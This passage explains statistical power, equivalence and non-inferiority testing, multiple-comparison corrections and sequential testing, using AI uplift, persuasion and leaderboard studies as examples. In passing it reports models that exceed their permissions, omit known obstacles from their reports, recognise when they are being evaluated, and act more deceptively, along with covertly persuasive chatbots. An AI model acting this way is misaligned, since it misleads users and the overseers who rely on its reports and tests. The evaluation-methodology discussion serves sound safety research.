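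Some intervals are narrow enough to exclude every difference that would matter. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether conversations with AI models shift people's political views. The researchers chose in advance the smallest effect they would care about. Models instructed to argue for one side clearly shifted people's views. For models without such instructions, the interval included zero but excluded that smallest effect, which is good evidence that any effect was negligible.

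Other intervals include both zero and an effect large enough to worry about. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used 179 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to test whether the launch of ChatGPT pulled the crowd's forecasts towards those of AI models. After adjusting for the crowd's movement towards the truth, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts, with an interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. Spiro accepts that this interval rules out neither zero nor a meaningful effect.

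An interval can also be too wide to support a conclusion. Spiro compared human and AI errors across five topics and found a correlation of −0.28 after the launch, with a p-value of 0.65. With only five data points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.93 to 0.80, which is most of the possible range. The correlation before the launch was 0.87, and Spiro takes the fall as a sign that human and AI errors had become less alike, but even a drop that large has a p-value of about 0.10.

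A finding of no difference can rule out a large difference without ruling out a small one. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI model that talked people out of conspiracy theories, and found that it worked about equally well when it was instructed only to give relevant facts, not to persuade. That version reduced belief by about 12 points, and its effect differed from the standard version's by 0.55 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 4.9. The instruction to persuade therefore can't account for most of the effect, but it might account for 3 points of it. The paper also reports a Bayes factor of 9, which means the data are nine times as likely if there is no difference as under the particular alternative the researchers specified.

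### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Biosecurity researchers worry that AI models could help people with little training make dangerous viruses. Uplift studies test this by giving some participants an AI model and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was the largest such study in a physical laboratory at the time.

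In the summer of 2025 the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could search the web, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

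| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio in the top row runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access may have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, a success rate of 17%, for a significant result at the one-sided 5% threshold.

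Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which about 75 people per group would have detected with 90% power. In a companion survey, experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, for which groups of that size would still have given about 77% power. The actual rates were far lower. The next table shows which effects the study could have detected if the true rate without AI was the internet group's 6.6%.

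| True success rate with AI | Ratio | Power of this study | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 | 15% | 1,300 |
| 13.2% | 2 | 39% | 250 |
| 19.8% | 3 | 79% | 80 |

If AI had doubled novices' chances of completing the core tasks, the study would probably not have detected it. Hong and colleagues similarly calculate that the study had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (to about 17%).

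Their other analyses suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The difference in growing cells is significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and leaving out the others partly undoes the randomisation, because AI access may have affected who kept coming. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and nobody can complete a late step without the earlier ones. For each task, their statistical model gave a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

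After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The upper limit happens to match the one for the main outcome, but it applies to a single task rather than the whole sequence.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". That seems too strong. The results make a large effect on a typical task unlikely, but for the full sequence, which matters most for biosecurity, they are compatible with a doubling of the completion rate. The models are also now more than a year old, and the novices may not have used them well. Two in five novices with AI access never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful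 than any AI model.

### An earlier dispute about the threshold

An earlier uplift study shows how much such a conclusion can depend on the significance threshold. For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher out of 10 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students.

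OpenAI reported that neither difference was significant. Because it had compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, it applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction.

Either threshold can be defended. Among dozens of comparisons, a few will pass the 5% threshold by chance. But overall accuracy was an obvious main question, and the correction made a small study much less sensitive. With 25 experts on each side, a one-sided test at 5% has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.7 standard deviations. Correcting for 50 comparisons (five measures, five tasks and two groups) would raise that to about 1.1, more than the 0.8 that Cohen labelled "large". OpenAI did not take the results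 as reassuring, and wrote that GPT-4 may help experts find information about making biological threats. It could not simply recruit many more people, because every participant learned something about making such threats, and OpenAI wanted to limit how many people did.

OpenAI also counted answers that scored at least 8 out of 10, the level it chose as a sign of concern. More people with GPT-4 reached that score on almost every task, though again the differences were not statistically significant. But OpenAI said it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Without such a figure, even a very large study could not establish that GPT-4's effect was too small to matter.

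### Why power computed from the result adds nothing

Hong and colleagues' power figures are useful because they are for effect sizes that don't depend on the measured difference between the groups. Researchers sometimes calculate power for the effect they just observed instead. Spiro does this for the Metaculus result and reports about 23%, which only restates the p-value.

Let z be the estimate divided by its standard error. If the true effect equals the estimate, the curve of possible results is centred at z, so

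observed power ≈ Φ(z − 1.96)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard errors from its centre. The p-value also depends only on z, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power. A p-value of 0.05 always gives 50%, 0.10 gives 38% and 0.50 gives 10%, whatever the study and however many people took part. (Spiro's z is 0.92, which gives 15% by this formula and 23% with the one-sided line at 1.645.)

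A non-significant result always comes with observed power below 50%. Researchers who cite that low power to explain a non-significant result are only restating the result. They can't use observed power to tell whether the study missed a real effect or there was no effect to find.

Spiro's interval is more informative, and so is the minimum detectable effect, which is 6.3% of the way to the models' forecasts. Spiro's suggestion that about 500 questions would be enough to detect an effect of the observed size looks like a mistake. The minimum detectable effect would have to shrink by a factor of 2.7, which takes about 1,300 questions by the square-root law.

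### An experiment that can measure a small effect

People also worry that AI chatbots could change users' political views without their noticing. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) contrasts experiments, where effects are large and the best models persuade people better than champion debaters do, with real life, where evidence of AI persuasion is lacking. Tadepalli concludes that success in experiments does not carry over to real life. But a lack of evidence is hard to interpret unless someone has looked in a way that would have found an effect if there were one.

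Eight days later, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reported an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

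If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups has a standard error of 0.044 standard deviations. The interval for the effect of covert persuasion would then run from about −0.05 to 0.12, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. On these figures, the effect may well be zero, but it is very unlikely to be more than about a third as large as the effect of the open conversation. Detecting a true effect of 0.034 standard deviations with 80% power would take about 13,600 people per group.

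This result is much more informative than the one for novices in the laboratory, although neither simple comparison is statistically significant. An effect this small could still matter, because one point could decide a close vote, but even the upper end of the interval is modest compared with the effect of the open conversation. The result also covers only eight weeks and one policy, and the chatbot had to wait for users to raise the topic.

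### How to test whether a new model is "about the same"

Researchers who want to show that a difference is negligible can reverse the usual test. They first fix a margin, the largest difference they would accept, and then try to reject the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large.

An equivalence test checks both directions. At the 5% threshold, two groups pass if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero. (The interval is 90% because each side has its own 5% test.) A non-inferiority test checks only that the new treatment or model is not materially worse, so it needs only one limit:

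measured worsening + 1.645 × SE < margin

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they can choose one that their result passes. By the rough figures above, the covert persuasion result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations but pass one with a margin of 0.11.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations". Suppose one of these evaluations records how often an agent exceeds its permissions, the old model does so in 4% of runs, and the developer has set a non-inferiority margin of 1 percentage point. The table shows invented results.

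| Runs of each model | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Measured worsening (points) | Upper limit (points) | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 (4%) | 8 (4%) | 0 | 3.2 | No |
| 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 42 (4.2%) | 0.2 | 1.7 | No |
| 5,000 | 200 (4%) | 210 (4.2%) | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 20,000 | 800 (4%) | 900 (4.5%) | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes |

With 200 runs, the two models score the same, but the new model could still be failing almost twice as often as the old one. In the last row, the new model is both significantly worse than the old one (p-value about 1%) and non-inferior to it, because it is worse by less than the margin.

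If the two models are equally good, the number of runs of each model for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

At a failure rate p of 4%, that is about 4,750 runs. With 1,000 runs, an equally good model would pass only 31% of the time. If the new model is really half a point worse, which the margin allows, the test needs about 20,000 runs, because only half a point of the margin is left. Running both models on the same scenarios can reduce these numbers.

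A developer who relies on an ordinary significance test instead has a perverse incentive to run fewer trials, because a smaller sample makes the test easier to pass. If the new model's true failure rate is 5%, a point worse than the old model's, the test will find "no significant difference" about four times in five with 1,000 runs of each model, and more than nine times in ten with 200. A non-inferiority test is harder to pass with a small sample.

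Choosing the margin requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. If the original failure rate is 4%, a margin of one percentage point allows a quarter more failures. Small declines can also add up. If each of five successive models is 0.8 points worse than the one before, each is within the margin, but the last fails twice as often as the original. Comparing each new model with a fixed older one as well as its predecessor would reveal this.

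The word "most" in "most evaluations" is another weakness, because good results on nine tests do not cancel a bad result on the tenth. OpenAI's system card adds that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. To claim that nothing got materially worse, a developer needs a margin for each test, and here the claim would be doubtful for at least one.

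None of this helps if a score no longer means what it did for earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he concludes from similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some evidence against this view. Models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, and models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. This suggests that the scores remain useful for ranking models, but not that a one-point difference in a test means a one-point difference in real use.

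### Which error is worse?

Cohen's convention treats a false positive as four times as serious as a false negative. In its 2024 study, OpenAI argued that tests for dangerous capabilities may need the opposite balance. Statisticians developed many of their methods to stop researchers from announcing effects that do not exist, but the main purpose of a safety test is to detect real dangers.

Relaxing the threshold is one way to act on this argument. Suppose AI access would double novices' success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and a study has as many participants as Hong and colleagues'. Raising the one-sided threshold from 5% to 20% would raise the chance of detecting the effect from 39% to 70%. It would also raise the share of harmless models that set off a false alarm from 5% to 20%.

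Whether relaxing the threshold is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each error is. If one model in ten has this effect, then among 1,000 models the relaxed threshold catches 31 more dangerous ones and wrongly flags 135 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio could be far higher for a model that helps people make viruses, and is probably lower for an agent that sometimes formats a report badly.

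A stricter approach is to presume that a model is dangerous until a non-inferiority test shows otherwise. For example, a developer might have to show that AI access less than doubles novices' success rate. Hong and colleagues' main result would fail this test because its interval extends to 2.62, above the limit of 2. Even if AI gave no help, a trial would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing. That is nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and each person would have to work in a laboratory for eight weeks.

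False alarms do harm too. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October 2026 after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than the previous one and tended to go beyond authorised tasks. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Nothing suggests that this alarm was false, but a false one would also have stopped the launch and kept a useful model from customers.

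Frequent false alarms also make people less likely to act on real ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, about 72% of alarms would be false at the relaxed threshold, compared with 53% at the usual threshold. Developers who have investigated several false alarms may start to explain away the next alarm.

Much of the disagreement is about what should happen after an alarm. OpenAI described its 2024 test as a possible "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing. If an alarm leads only to a larger study, a false alarm wastes some time and money, and a threshold of 20% may be sensible. If an alarm would lead the developer to cancel a release, the developer has reason to demand stronger evidence first, though waiting is safe only if the model stays unreleased.

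## How do many comparisons and early stopping change the numbers?

A 5% threshold limits false positives in a single test, but evaluators usually run more than one. Comparing every pair among 20 models takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 tests. If all the models are equally good, 9.5 of those tests will be significant on average, and the chance of at least one false positive is about 92%.

### What a correction costs

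With 190 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.026% (5% divided by 190), so a difference must reach 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. The chance of one or more false positives is then at most 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

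In the sample-size formula, only the 1.96 changes, rising to 3.65. This raises the multiplier from 7.85 to (3.65 + 0.84)², or about 20.2, so the evaluator needs 2.6 times as many trials for 80% power. The last column of the table shows the power without additional trials.

| Models | Pairs | Standard errors needed | Trials, relative to one test | Power without extra trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
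| 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.81 | 1.7 | 50% |
| 20 | 190 | 3.65 | 2.6 | 20% |
| 37 | 666 | 3.96 | 2.9 | 12% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.42 | 3.5 | 5% |

The number of trials needed rises fastest over the first few comparisons. Going from one test to ten raises it by 70%, while going from 190 to 4,950 raises it by only 37%. For models that score near 50% on the same questions, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,900 questions when comparing one pair and 12,600 when comparing all pairs among 20 models.

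In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) calculated how correcting for many comparisons changed the minimum detectable effect in an audit of 37 language models. The models filled in workplace psychology questionnaires as if they were particular employees, and the researchers compared their answers with those of real people. With 100 respondents, the minimum detectable effect was 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison and 0.48 after correction for all 666 pairs of models. With that correction, detecting an effect of 0.28 would take about 294 respondents.

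The audit also changed one detail of a respondent's profile at a time. Changing the gender shifted the answers by 0.12 standard deviations, far below the minimum of 0.50 that group of tests could detect after correction. Detecting a shift that small would take about 1,700 respondents with the correction, or about 540 in a single planned test.

### Holm's method and the false-discovery rate

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/m, where m is the number of tests. If it is at or below that threshold, the method compares the next with 5%/(m − 1), then 5%/(m − 2), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni because each correct rejection leaves one fewer null hypothesis that could produce a false positive. Holm's method never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so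 there is little reason besides simplicity to prefer Bonferroni.

Both methods limit the chance of making any false claim. Someone screening hundreds of differences may be content if only a small share of the claims are false. The false-discovery rate is the share of claims that are false, averaged over repeated experiments. The usual way to control it, devised by the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, again starts by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The researcher then finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 5%/m, and declares that result and all those before it significant.

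Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.0053, 0.012, 0.019, 0.024 and 0.041, plus four above 0.2.

| Method | Thresholds for the smallest p-values in turn | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 each time | 6 |
| False-discovery rate | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025, 0.030 | 5 |
| Holm | 0.005, 0.0056, 0.0063 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 0.005 each time | 1 |

Controlling the false-discovery rate takes more trials when fewer comparisons involve a real difference. With 190 comparisons, reaching 80% power takes roughly 1.3 times as many trials as a single test if half involve a real difference, and about 1.9 times as many if only ten do. The method's standard proof covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but comparisons that share models do not clearly meet either condition.

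Making fewer comparisons is often better than any correction. An evaluator who only wants to know whether any of 19 new models beats an existing one needs 19 tests, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. A Bonferroni correction then multiplies the number of trials required by 1.9 instead of 2.6.

### The best of several tries

Developers often try many prompts, training checkpoints or runs and report the best result. This has a similar effect to running many significance tests, because the best result is partly due to luck.

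Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between identical runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified. If someone runs such an agent several times and reports only the highest score, that score will on average exceed the agent's true level by the amounts below.

| Runs tried | Excess in standard deviations | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
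| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

If a developer compares the best of ten runs of a new agent with one run of an equally good old agent, the new agent will score higher ten times in eleven. Its lead will be statistically significant about 14% of the time, instead of 2.5%, if the test ignores the selection.

Checkpoints and prompts usually differ in quality as well as luck, so it still makes sense to choose the one with the highest score. If the true scores of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and chance adds noise with the same standard deviation, the top scorer will appear to be about 3.3 points above the average checkpoint, but only half of that lead is real. The developer can measure the real part by running the chosen checkpoint again and reporting only the new result. It is better to use new questions for this than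 to repeat the old ones, because a checkpoint can also win by happening to suit the old questions.

Public leaderboards let developers make this kind of selection. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.0 standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three variants, which would reduce the excess to 0.85 standard errors. They also want every submitted variant's score to be published, which would let readers allow for the selection.

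Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site. The site's operators disputed the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Votes cast after a model's release would also gradually correct a lucky score.

### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed which model ranked first in a set of Chatbot Arena data. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and then recalculates the ranking exactly.

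The site's ranking gives each model a score and predicts the chance of a win from the gap between two scores. Surprising results change the scores most. If a model has a 90% predicted chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it. The two removed votes were losses by a version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, so this result does not measure sampling error. When they removed votes at random instead, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials, even though each trial removed 1% of the data, or about 575 votes. Removing a random 1% of votes typically shifts the gap between two models by only about a tenth of its standard error. Since the leader lost its place in 23% of the trials, its lead must have been less than a tenth of a standard error. The top two models were so close that an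 ordinary confidence interval would have shown a tie.

Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that account for uncertainty by giving models the same place if their confidence intervals overlap. In that ranking, it took 29 votes to change which models shared first place. That is still a tiny fraction of the votes, but any rule with a sharp cut-off will have some cases very close to it.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) introduced this check and points out that this sensitivity does not disappear as the sample grows. In 10,000 tosses of a coin with 52% heads, removing 400 heads, or 4% of the tosses, erases the bias. In a million tosses, erasing it takes removing 40,000 heads, which is also 4%, even though the estimated bias is ten times as many standard errors from zero.

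Any small effect looks fragile by this standard. The Physicians' Health Study found a difference in heart attacks of five standard errors, yet removing 56 carefully chosen men from the placebo group, or 0.25% of all participants, would make it non-significant. This does not suggest that the result was a fluke, since chance would almost never remove exactly those men. The check is more useful for finding observations that deserve a second look, such as votes that may have been misclicks. Unlike the usual standard errors, it also does not assume that votes are independent.

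### What happens if you keep checking?

Testing results repeatedly as they arrive turns one comparison into many. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin up to 2,500 times, runs a test after every 250 tosses, and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. With these ten checks, the chance of a false positive is about 19%. It is 8% with two checks, 14% with five and 32% with fifty, and with no limit on the number of tosses the result will eventually be significant. Each check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result, and the experimenter stops when it does, even if more tosses would have made the result non-significant again.

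Extending an experiment that narrowly missed significance has the same effect. An evaluator who runs 500 trials, gets a p-value of 8% and adds another 500 has checked twice. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues warn robotics researchers about this in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), because tests of real robots often have only 10 to 60 trials and adding a few more is tempting.

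Correcting for multiple comparisons does not correct for repeated checking. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reports a simulation in which six equally good models answered 2,000 questions. The confidence intervals for the models' ranks used Holm's correction across pairs. With one planned check, at least one interval was wrong in 3% to 4% of runs. With 200 checks, at least one was wrong at some point in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test.

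### Planning the checks in advance

Clinical researchers deal with this through group-sequential designs. They choose the maximum number of trials and the number of checks, and then raise the line for significance so that the chance of crossing it at any check is 5% in total. Pocock's design uses the same line every time. O'Brien and Fleming's starts with a very high line and lowers it. (The aspirin board's rule of three standard errors was a strict version of the same idea.)

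The table shows both designs for detecting a 52% coin with 80% power and five equally spaced checks.

| Design | Standard errors needed at each check | Maximum tosses | Average tosses if the coin is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 1.96 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Pocock | 2.41 every time | 6,000 | 3,900 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28, 2.04 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

Either design reduces the average number of tosses by about a fifth if the bias is real. Pocock's design can stop sooner when an effect is large, but it needs a larger maximum number of tosses. O'Brien and Fleming's adds only about 3% to the maximum, so there seems little reason not to use it when interim checks are practical.

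Early stopping saves more questions when the true difference is larger than the evaluator planned for. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used Pocock's design to compare 1,000 pairs of leading models on 14,400 questions about images. After each batch of questions, they tested the difference against the adjusted significance threshold and either stopped or ran another batch. When two models differed by more than 2 points, this usually saved at least 60% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set. They also stopped early when two models were clearly within 2 points of each other, which saved many questions for nearly equal pairs.

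Arviv and colleagues' sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%, partly because the sequential test could use up to twelve times as many questions. They did not correct for the number of pairs, so a whole leaderboard built this way would still contain too many false positives.

### Tests that allow a check at any time

A group-sequential design requires a schedule for checking the results, but an anytime-valid test keeps its false-positive rate however often the evaluator checks them and whatever the reason for stopping. Khosravi and Huo build their anytime-valid test from an imaginary bet that model A is better than model B.

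A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it, say 12%, on A at each question. If only A is right, the gambler's money grows by 12%. If only B is right, it shrinks by 12%, and if both are right or both are wrong, it stays the same. When A is no better than B, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every question and declare A better as soon as the gambler reaches 20 units.

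The best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models, so Khosravi and Huo average the money of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, only A was right on 95 and only B on 65. A single planned one-sided test gives a p-value of about 1%. The five gamblers end with an average of about 6 units, short of the required 20, which they would reach after about 1,500 questions if the same pattern continued. When two models are close, checking at any time therefore takes many more questions than a single planned test.

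With 20 models, there are 380 possible claims that one model is better than another, so a Bonferroni correction raises the gambler's target for each claim from 20 units to 20 × 380 = 7,600. Because a winning gambler's money grows exponentially, reaching 7,600 units takes only about three times as many questions as reaching 20.

In the simulation with six tied models and 200 checks, this kind of test produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. Khosravi and Huo also applied it to the results of 395 models on the knowledge test MMLU, dropping each model once it was clear whether it was in the top three. Sorting all 395 this way took 6.2% of the full evaluation, mainly because most of the models were far below the top three. Sorting only the 20 highest-scoring models took 31%. These figures are for accuracy on MMLU's own questions, not on all similar questions.

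The same kind of bet can produce a running confidence interval for one model's score. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) place a separate bet against each possible score and keep the scores that the bets have not yet ruled out. They also tried to narrow the interval faster by choosing questions based on older models' results, but choosing at random sometimes worked better.

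A sequential test can be more efficient if the evaluator sets a maximum number of trials. Snyder and colleagues designed a test of this kind for robots, and it needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on more efficient evaluation in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and caution that comparing models that perform similarly may still require almost the full benchmark. Testing in stages can also take longer than running all the trials at once.

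All these methods need the questions in random order. If a benchmark begins with its easiest questions, or with ten variants of one template, an early lead may reflect only those questions.

Stopping when an estimate is precise enough, as the UK AI Security Institute's software does, avoids the incentive to stop on a lucky result. But when successes are rare, an estimate can seem precise too soon. Suppose the rule is to stop once a 97% Bayesian interval is less than 5 points wide. With a uniform prior and no successes, that happens after about 80 trials. A model that completes a dangerous task 1% of the time has about a 44% chance of never succeeding in 80 trials. Pilditch therefore makes the software treat the interval as five times as wide when the measured success rate is below 1%. In this example, testing would continue to about 415 trials, and the chance of seeing no successes would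 fall below 2%.

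## When is a significant small difference not a real one?

Suppose someone recording the tosses of a fair coin mistakes one tail in 50 for a head. The recorded rate of heads is then 51% on average. More tosses reduce the chance error, but not this systematic error of one percentage point. The table shows how often the fair coin would test as biased at the 5% significance threshold.

| Tosses | Standard error (points) | The one-point error, in standard errors | Chance of a significant result |
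|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 5.5% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 52% |
| 40,000 | 0.25 | 4 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 20 | almost 100% |

The p-values are correct, since a fair coin with an accurate assistant would almost never give such results. But a p-value cannot distinguish a biased coin from an inaccurate assistant, and more tosses only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. The typical total error is √(standard error² + systematic error²), so going from 10,000 tosses to a million reduces it only from 1.12 points to 1.00.

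A one-point error hardly matters to someone measuring a 30-point difference. It is a problem for small effects, because an experiment large enough to detect a one-point effect is also large enough for a one-point error to produce a statistically significant result.

### A dispute about telepathy

Utts brought up the aspirin repeats to defend much more contentious experiments on telepathy. In a ganzfeld experiment, a "receiver" lies back in red light with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and white noise in the ears, and describes whatever comes to mind while a "sender" in another room looks at a picture or film clip. Afterwards the receiver or a judge looks at four pictures or clips and chooses the one that best fits the description. A random guess would pick the one the sender saw 25% of the time.

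Some of these experiments gave significant results and many did not. Utts argued that failures were to be expected because the median experiment had only 28 trials. If the true hit rate is 33%, an experiment of that size has 18% power, and reaching 95% power takes 345 trials. Utts also pooled 13 non-significant experiments and found 106 hits in 367 trials, or 29%, which is just significant (one-sided p = 0.0485).

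The power calculation is correct, but it predicts too few significant results. Of the 28 experiments that reported their hits, 43% were significant, more than twice the 18% that Utts's hit rate of 33% implies. That rate came from Rosenthal, who had lowered the observed average of 38% to allow for flaws and unpublished studies. At a hit rate of 38%, an experiment with 28 trials has about 36% power, which is much closer to 43%. The share of significant results therefore fits the observed hit rate better than the lowered one.

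The psychologist Ray Hyman, the main critic, thought many of the successes were false positives, because experimenters could choose among four measures of success. He estimated by simulation that this choice raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to 22%. (Four tests at exactly 5% cannot give more than 20%, so 22% looks slightly high.) The parapsychologist Charles Honorton responded by applying a single measure, the number of hits, to every experiment that reported it, which gave the 43%. The significant results came from six of ten independent investigators. In 1986 Hyman and Honorton agreed that selective reporting and multiple analyses could not reasonably explain the overall effect.

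The remaining possible explanation was flawed procedures. Some experiments had poor randomisation, and in others the receiver judged the same prints the sender had handled, which might carry fingerprints. Hyman estimated that an experiment without the three flaws most closely linked to success would have a hit rate of 27%. David Saunders, a specialist in psychological measurement, objected that Hyman had picked that set of three from 84 possible sets, which was itself a kind of multiple testing. Harris and Rosenthal found no significant link between flaws and success, but Hyman replied that a test on 28 experiments had almost no power to find one. He called it ironic that Utts, of all people, relied on that test. Utts answered that three of the six flaws in the analysis were associated with less success.

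Even an occasional leak could matter. If the receiver learned the answer in one session out of nine and guessed in the others, the hit rate would be 33%. The statistician Frederick Mosteller, commenting on Utts's article, recalled discovering that he could read the backs of his own telepathy cards as clearly as the faces when light hit them from a certain angle.

Honorton answered the criticism with an automated experiment. A computer chose the target, and the experimenter who dealt with the receiver did not know what it was. Between 1983 and 1989 the experiment produced 122 hits in 355 sessions, or 34% (p = 0.00005). Hyman called the results intriguing but wanted independent laboratories to replicate them. All eight experimenters had used the same equipment in the same laboratory, so an undiscovered fault there could have affected every session.

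### Larger and stricter tests

In 1999 the psychologists Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman pooled 30 later experiments and found an average effect close to zero. Utts counted the hits instead and got 327 in 1,198 trials, or 27%, which is significant (p = 0.036). Tressoldi and Storm (2023), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, describe both analyses and add their own of 113 results from 1974 to 2020. They estimate that the hit rate is 3.8 points above chance (interval 1.7 to 5.9) and conclude that the effect is real. But their estimate for the median experiment is close to zero, so a minority of experiments may account for most of the average.

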